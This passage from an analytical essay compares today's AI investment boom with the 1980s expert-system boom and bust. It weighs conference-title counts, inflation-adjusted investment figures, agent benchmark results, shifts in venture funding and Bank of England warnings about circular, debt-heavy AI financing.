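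This was a fair description of 2021, and a small winter did follow for self-driving cars. Huxiu's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a Chinese study of 914 AI companies, reports that their funding fell from $11.1 billion in 2021 to $1.7 billion in 2023, then recovered to $18.7 billion in the first eleven months of 2026. Conversational AI arrived much sooner, with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), generative AI spread faster in its first three years than the personal computer or the internet had.

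Later sceptics were more specific. Storm's *The AI Bubble and the U.S. Economy* (2025) argued that the world had reached "peak GenAI" and that the technology was failing to deliver. Gary Marcus's *The AI bubble is all over now baby* forecast that 2026 would probably be the year everything fell apart, because LLMs were too unreliable to earn large profits. By early December 2026 share prices had fallen sharply, but AI companies had raised far more money than in 2025 and their models had become much more capable. Marcus added that LLMs would continue to exist, so he was forecasting a financial crash more than the end of the technology.

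### Senator's comparison

Ted Senator's paper for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is a historical essay. As evidence, he counted the paper titles in the association's past proceedings that contained "expert" or "expert system", and those that contained "large language model" or "LLM".

The first conference, in 1980, had eight papers with expert-system terms in their titles, and the 1982 conference had nine. He found LLM terms in one title in 2022, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. He notes that the early conferences were much smaller, so these counts exaggerate the difference in enthusiasm, but he does not give their totals.

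His counts for the association's separate applications conference are more useful because he gives the totals. That conference began in 1989 and at first accepted only systems already in use.

| Year | Papers on deployed systems | Titles with the fashionable term | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 30 | 6 ("expert") | 20% |
| 1991 | 21 | 8 ("expert") | 38% |
| 1992 | 19 | 1 ("expert") | 5% |
| 2025 | 9 | 4 ("LLM") | 44% |

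By this measure LLMs in 2025 were only slightly more dominant than expert systems in 1991, although nine papers is a very small number. Titles are also a poor warning of a bust, because the share of expert-system titles peaked in 1991, four years after the Lisp-machine market collapsed. Researchers had dropped the phrase earlier, since Senator found no expert-system titles at the main conference in those years.

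In both booms, Senator sees one technique dominating research, a need for special hardware, and many failed corporate trials. For the last point he cites a project at MIT that reported that 95% of companies' generative-AI pilots were failing. He also treats an LLM as another way of capturing knowledge, with internet text replacing interviews with experts.

He also observes, too briefly, that expert systems in the 1980s often automated only a small part of a professional's work. A program that diagnosed diseases saved doctors little time, because they spend most of their day on other things. This could limit the value of an LLM too, however well it performs its part of a job.

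The differences he lists are also substantial. An LLM's knowledge is much broader than any set of rules, though it is unchecked and hard to inspect. Small firms made Lisp machines in small numbers, mainly for research laboratories, while some of the world's richest companies make today's AI hardware and connect it to the rest of their computing. Today's boom also involves far more money.

He then describes three ways a boom can end:

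- **Disillusionment:** the technology fails to meet inflated expectations, funding dries up, and researchers avoid the term AI. He puts expert systems here.
- **Realism:** the bubble deflates slowly while people learn what the technology can do, and it becomes one component of larger systems.
- **Explosion:** the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet eventually did.

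Senator thinks and hopes that slow deflation is the most likely ending. He accepts that LLMs could cause an explosion, and worries that a race between companies could cause a disaster, followed by heavy regulation and a loss of funding. But he gives no probabilities for the three endings and names no early signs that would distinguish them, so the paper is more useful as a list of possibilities than as a forecast.

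Some of his 2025 evidence is already out of date. He reported that 78% of organisations used AI, but the figure in Stanford HAI's newer edition is 88%. He also wrote that GPT-5 had made people more sceptical that larger models would lead to general intelligence. That was a reaction to one model in 2025, and results on the tests described below have changed considerably since then. The 95% failure rate also comes from 2025, so it doesn't measure how current systems perform.

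### How much bigger is this boom?

Senator compares about $1 billion of AI investment in 1985 with more than $252 billion of corporate investment in 2024. US consumer prices were about 2.9 times as high in 2024 as in 1985, so the 1985 figure is roughly $2.9 billion in 2024 dollars, and the 2024 figure is about 87 times as large. The newest total, for 2025, is $581.69 billion, more than 190 times the 1985 figure adjusted for inflation.

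These ratios look more exact than they are, because the totals count different things.

| Year | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | About $1 billion | Companies' spending on AI, mostly on their own departments |
| 2024 | $253 billion, as since revised | Private funding, mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes and share offerings involving AI companies |
| 2025 | $582 billion | The same |
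| 2026 (plans) | $490–520 billion | All capital spending by Google, Meta and Amazon |

Mergers and acquisitions made up $214 billion of the 2025 total, but an acquisition mostly moves money from a buyer to a company's previous owners and does not necessarily pay for new AI work. The total also leaves out what companies spend from their own revenue on internal AI projects. That kind of spending made up most of the 1985 figure.

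The planned capital spending in the last row comes from *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) and is more like the in-house spending of 1985. It includes some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Adding it to the investment totals could count the same money twice, because an AI company may raise money from investors and spend it on renting the computers that Google or Amazon has just bought.

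Comparing spending with the size of the economy removes the need to adjust for inflation. Huxiu puts capital spending by the four largest technology companies at 2.44% of US output. A billion dollars was about 0.02% of US output in 1985. The ratio is again around a hundred, with the same problem about warehouses. The current boom is clearly much larger, but that could mean either that it has further to fall or that its market is much larger.

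### Claims, hardware and pilots

The Computer History Museum invited company founders from three generations of AI to a public discussion on 7 October 2025. Kaplan was the only founder from the 1980s. According to the museum's *Is Today's AI Boom Different?* (2025), he said expert systems collapsed because the technology could not do what its sellers had promised. Asked whether the current boom was different, he answered, "It's different just like last time." He thinks today's industry also bases its business model on wrong assumptions, and he expects its collapse to have dire consequences for all of society.

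Adam Cheyer, who co-founded the company behind the voice assistant Siri, was more optimistic. He pointed out that AI was already solving mathematical problems that had been open for 50 years. His company had avoided the term AI when it was raising money, and called Siri a "do engine".

Kaplan blamed the technology, while Feigenbaum, another Teknowledge founder, blamed a chief executive. If Kaplan is right, the comparison with today depends heavily on whether LLMs can do what their sellers promise. This can be tested, and the results have changed quickly.

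The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. Most of the model's projects still fell short of the standard. But the expert system XCON improved only when people wrote more rules for it, and nothing in the record of expert systems resembles a gain of this size in thirteen months.

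The reason is that LLMs learn from data. The four-rule car program needed a new hand-written rule for each fault it did not cover. An LLM has already learned from a lot of text about starter motors, and the same model can discuss a loan application. This removes much of the work that made expert systems expensive to maintain. The computing for LLMs is also expensive, but customers do not have to become knowledge engineers to use one. OpenAI said in its September recap of DevDay 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users.

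Inflated claims are harder to dismiss. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026), a study of what companies disclose about AI, found that the number of passages mentioning AI kept rising between 2023 and 2025, but only about 12% to 14% of them described AI in operation. Among companies that mentioned AI in a given year, the share with at least one such passage fell from about 51% in the earlier period to 38% in the later one. This decline is only suggestive, because the comparison does not follow the same companies over time.

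Huxiu's study also collected 239 public promises about AI that had a target year. It counts 13 as met on time, five as met late, 17 as partly met and 89 as still unmet, and gives a success rate of about 10%. Those outcomes add up to 124, so the rate must leave out the other 115 promises, presumably because most of their deadlines have not arrived. The overoptimism is real, but the sample leans heavily on Elon Musk, who made 78 of the 239 promises, and on self-driving vehicles, which were the subject of 95.

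Many companies have moved beyond pilots with AI in general but not with agents, the systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The 2025 survey that Stanford HAI uses found that in nearly every business function, fewer than 10% of organisations had scaled up agents. About 64% said AI had improved innovation, and 36% said the same of profitability. These are managers' own impressions, from before the newest models. They fit a technology that is useful but has not yet paid for itself in most companies, which was also true of many expert systems.

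The hardware premise is the weakest of the three. In the 1980s, cheaper general-purpose workstations undercut the Lisp machine. The nearest equivalent today may be cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Bank of England has noted that these could cost less to run than proprietary models, though it raised this as a security problem. Open-weight models threaten companies that sell access to proprietary ones. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, is less exposed because cheap models still need chips.

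### Does the money leave AI, or move within it?

The AI winter after 1987 was severe. In *Between the Booms* (*Communications of the ACM*, 2024), Haigh writes that nobody wanted to fund AI start-ups any more and that research grants became harder to get. But universities kept teaching AI, and companies went on using encoded rules under the name "business logic". Total attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and reached its lowest point only around 1999.

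Huxiu's article gives the attendance figures that Harmon could not supply at the museum's 2018 meeting. Attendance at the AAAI conference fell 74%, from 5,334 in 1986 to 1,379 in 1993. The study treats this as the only time that money and people left AI together. Since then, it argues, investors have abandoned particular themes but kept funding the field as a whole.

Dongcha Beating, the Chinese media account that ran the study, took its 914 companies from industry rankings, stock-exchange lists, databases of defunct companies and research reports. It recorded 1,742 funding rounds and valuations, sorted them by theme and year, and converted the amounts into 2025 dollars. It could compare a theme's funding with the previous year's in 84 cases, and in 14 of them funding fell by more than half.

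Business-automation companies, for example, raised $5.1 billion in 2021 and then averaged less than $700 million a year over the next two years. Funding for computer vision fell 67% after its 2020 peak. Meanwhile, companies building the most advanced models raised $1.1 billion in 2022, $18 billion in 2023, $93.1 billion in 2025, and $294.2 billion in the first eleven months of 2026.

Total private investment in AI fell much less than the individual themes did. It dropped 28%, from $145.4 billion in 2021 to $104.3 billion in 2023, then rose to $344.7 billion in 2025. S&P Global (2026) found a similar pattern within generative AI. Nine of 14 early leaders had stalled by 2026, judged by their valuations, while the field as a whole thrived.

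This is good evidence against treating every failed AI company as the start of a winter. It has four limits as a forecast:

- The series for total investment starts in 2013. It cannot show what happened to AI funding in the 1990s and 2000s, so the claim that capital never left again after the 1980s goes beyond the data.
- The researchers looked for companies that had mattered in each theme, which misses many small failures. The database has only 25 companies that closed, were bought or otherwise exited before 2010.
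- Falling totals in one theme and rising totals in another do not prove that the same money moved. The study itself says that sovereign wealth funds, cloud companies and chip makers began making very large bets in 2025. Much of the money for advanced models may therefore have been new to AI.
- Investors need another theme to move to. In 2021 they had several, and AI took 35.3% of US venture capital. In 2026 it took 82.7%, and much of the money went to a few model companies.

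The fourth limit makes the present look more like the 1980s, when expert systems and the machines that ran them were nearly the whole industry. The study also includes an index of how overheated AI funding is, based on measures such as the time between a company's funding rounds. The index was −0.13 in 2021, 1.01 in 2025 and 2.43 in 2026. But it is calculated relative to 2016–2026, so it cannot show whether funding is more overheated in 2026 than it was in 1985.

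### A useful technology can still be a bubble

Evidence about capability doesn't settle whether investors have paid too much, as Haigh points out in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (*Communications of the ACM*, 2025). Railways transformed the United States in the nineteenth century, but overexcited investors built far too many, and J.P. Morgan later bought up struggling lines cheaply. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, briefly became the world's most valuable company in March 2000. Its sales and profits are now higher than they were then, but by the time Haigh wrote, it was no longer among the 50 most valuable companies.

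Haigh goes too far in saying that investors will "surely" lose even if generative AI lives up to the hype, since their returns depend on when they buy and at what price. Early investors can do very well out of a company that has never made a profit. *Understanding the LLM Bubble* (American Affairs, 2026) compares LLM companies with Uber for this reason. Uber's backers pursued a large stock-market flotation despite $33 billion in losses.

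Debt is the strongest current reason for concern. In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, the Bank of England described the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank expects the large cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). It estimates their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion. Lower expectations of AI revenue could strain those commitments.

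Circular financing matters because a company can fund its own sales. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it all on the maker's chips, the chip maker reports $10 billion in sales, but the AI company still has to find customers of its own. Something similar happened in the 1980s, when contractors bought expert-system shells and Lisp machines with DARPA's money.

The risk showed on a small scale in November, when Nvidia's shares lost about a quarter of their value even though its quarterly revenue had grown by 103% in a year (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Shares Lose 26% Through Nov. 28 as Market Reassesses Valuation*, 2026). When Symbolics got into trouble, by contrast, its sales were falling too. In *The AI Bubble*, a commentary from the same month, the economist Dean Baker (2026) welcomed the fall in AI shares because he thinks the bubble is sending money to the wrong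 places and will do more damage the longer it lasts.

The Bank was more cautious. It found that the November falls had barely affected other markets so far, and it credited AI investment with supporting global growth. But it worries that banks, bond funds and private lenders are now so closely connected through AI that trouble in one could spread to the others.

A debt crisis now could hurt many people who had never invested in AI, even if the technology kept improving and more than a billion people continued to use it. Expert systems never posed that danger. Symbolics' remaining assets sold for about $535,000 in 1995 and its shareholders got nothing, but hardly anyone outside the industry noticed.
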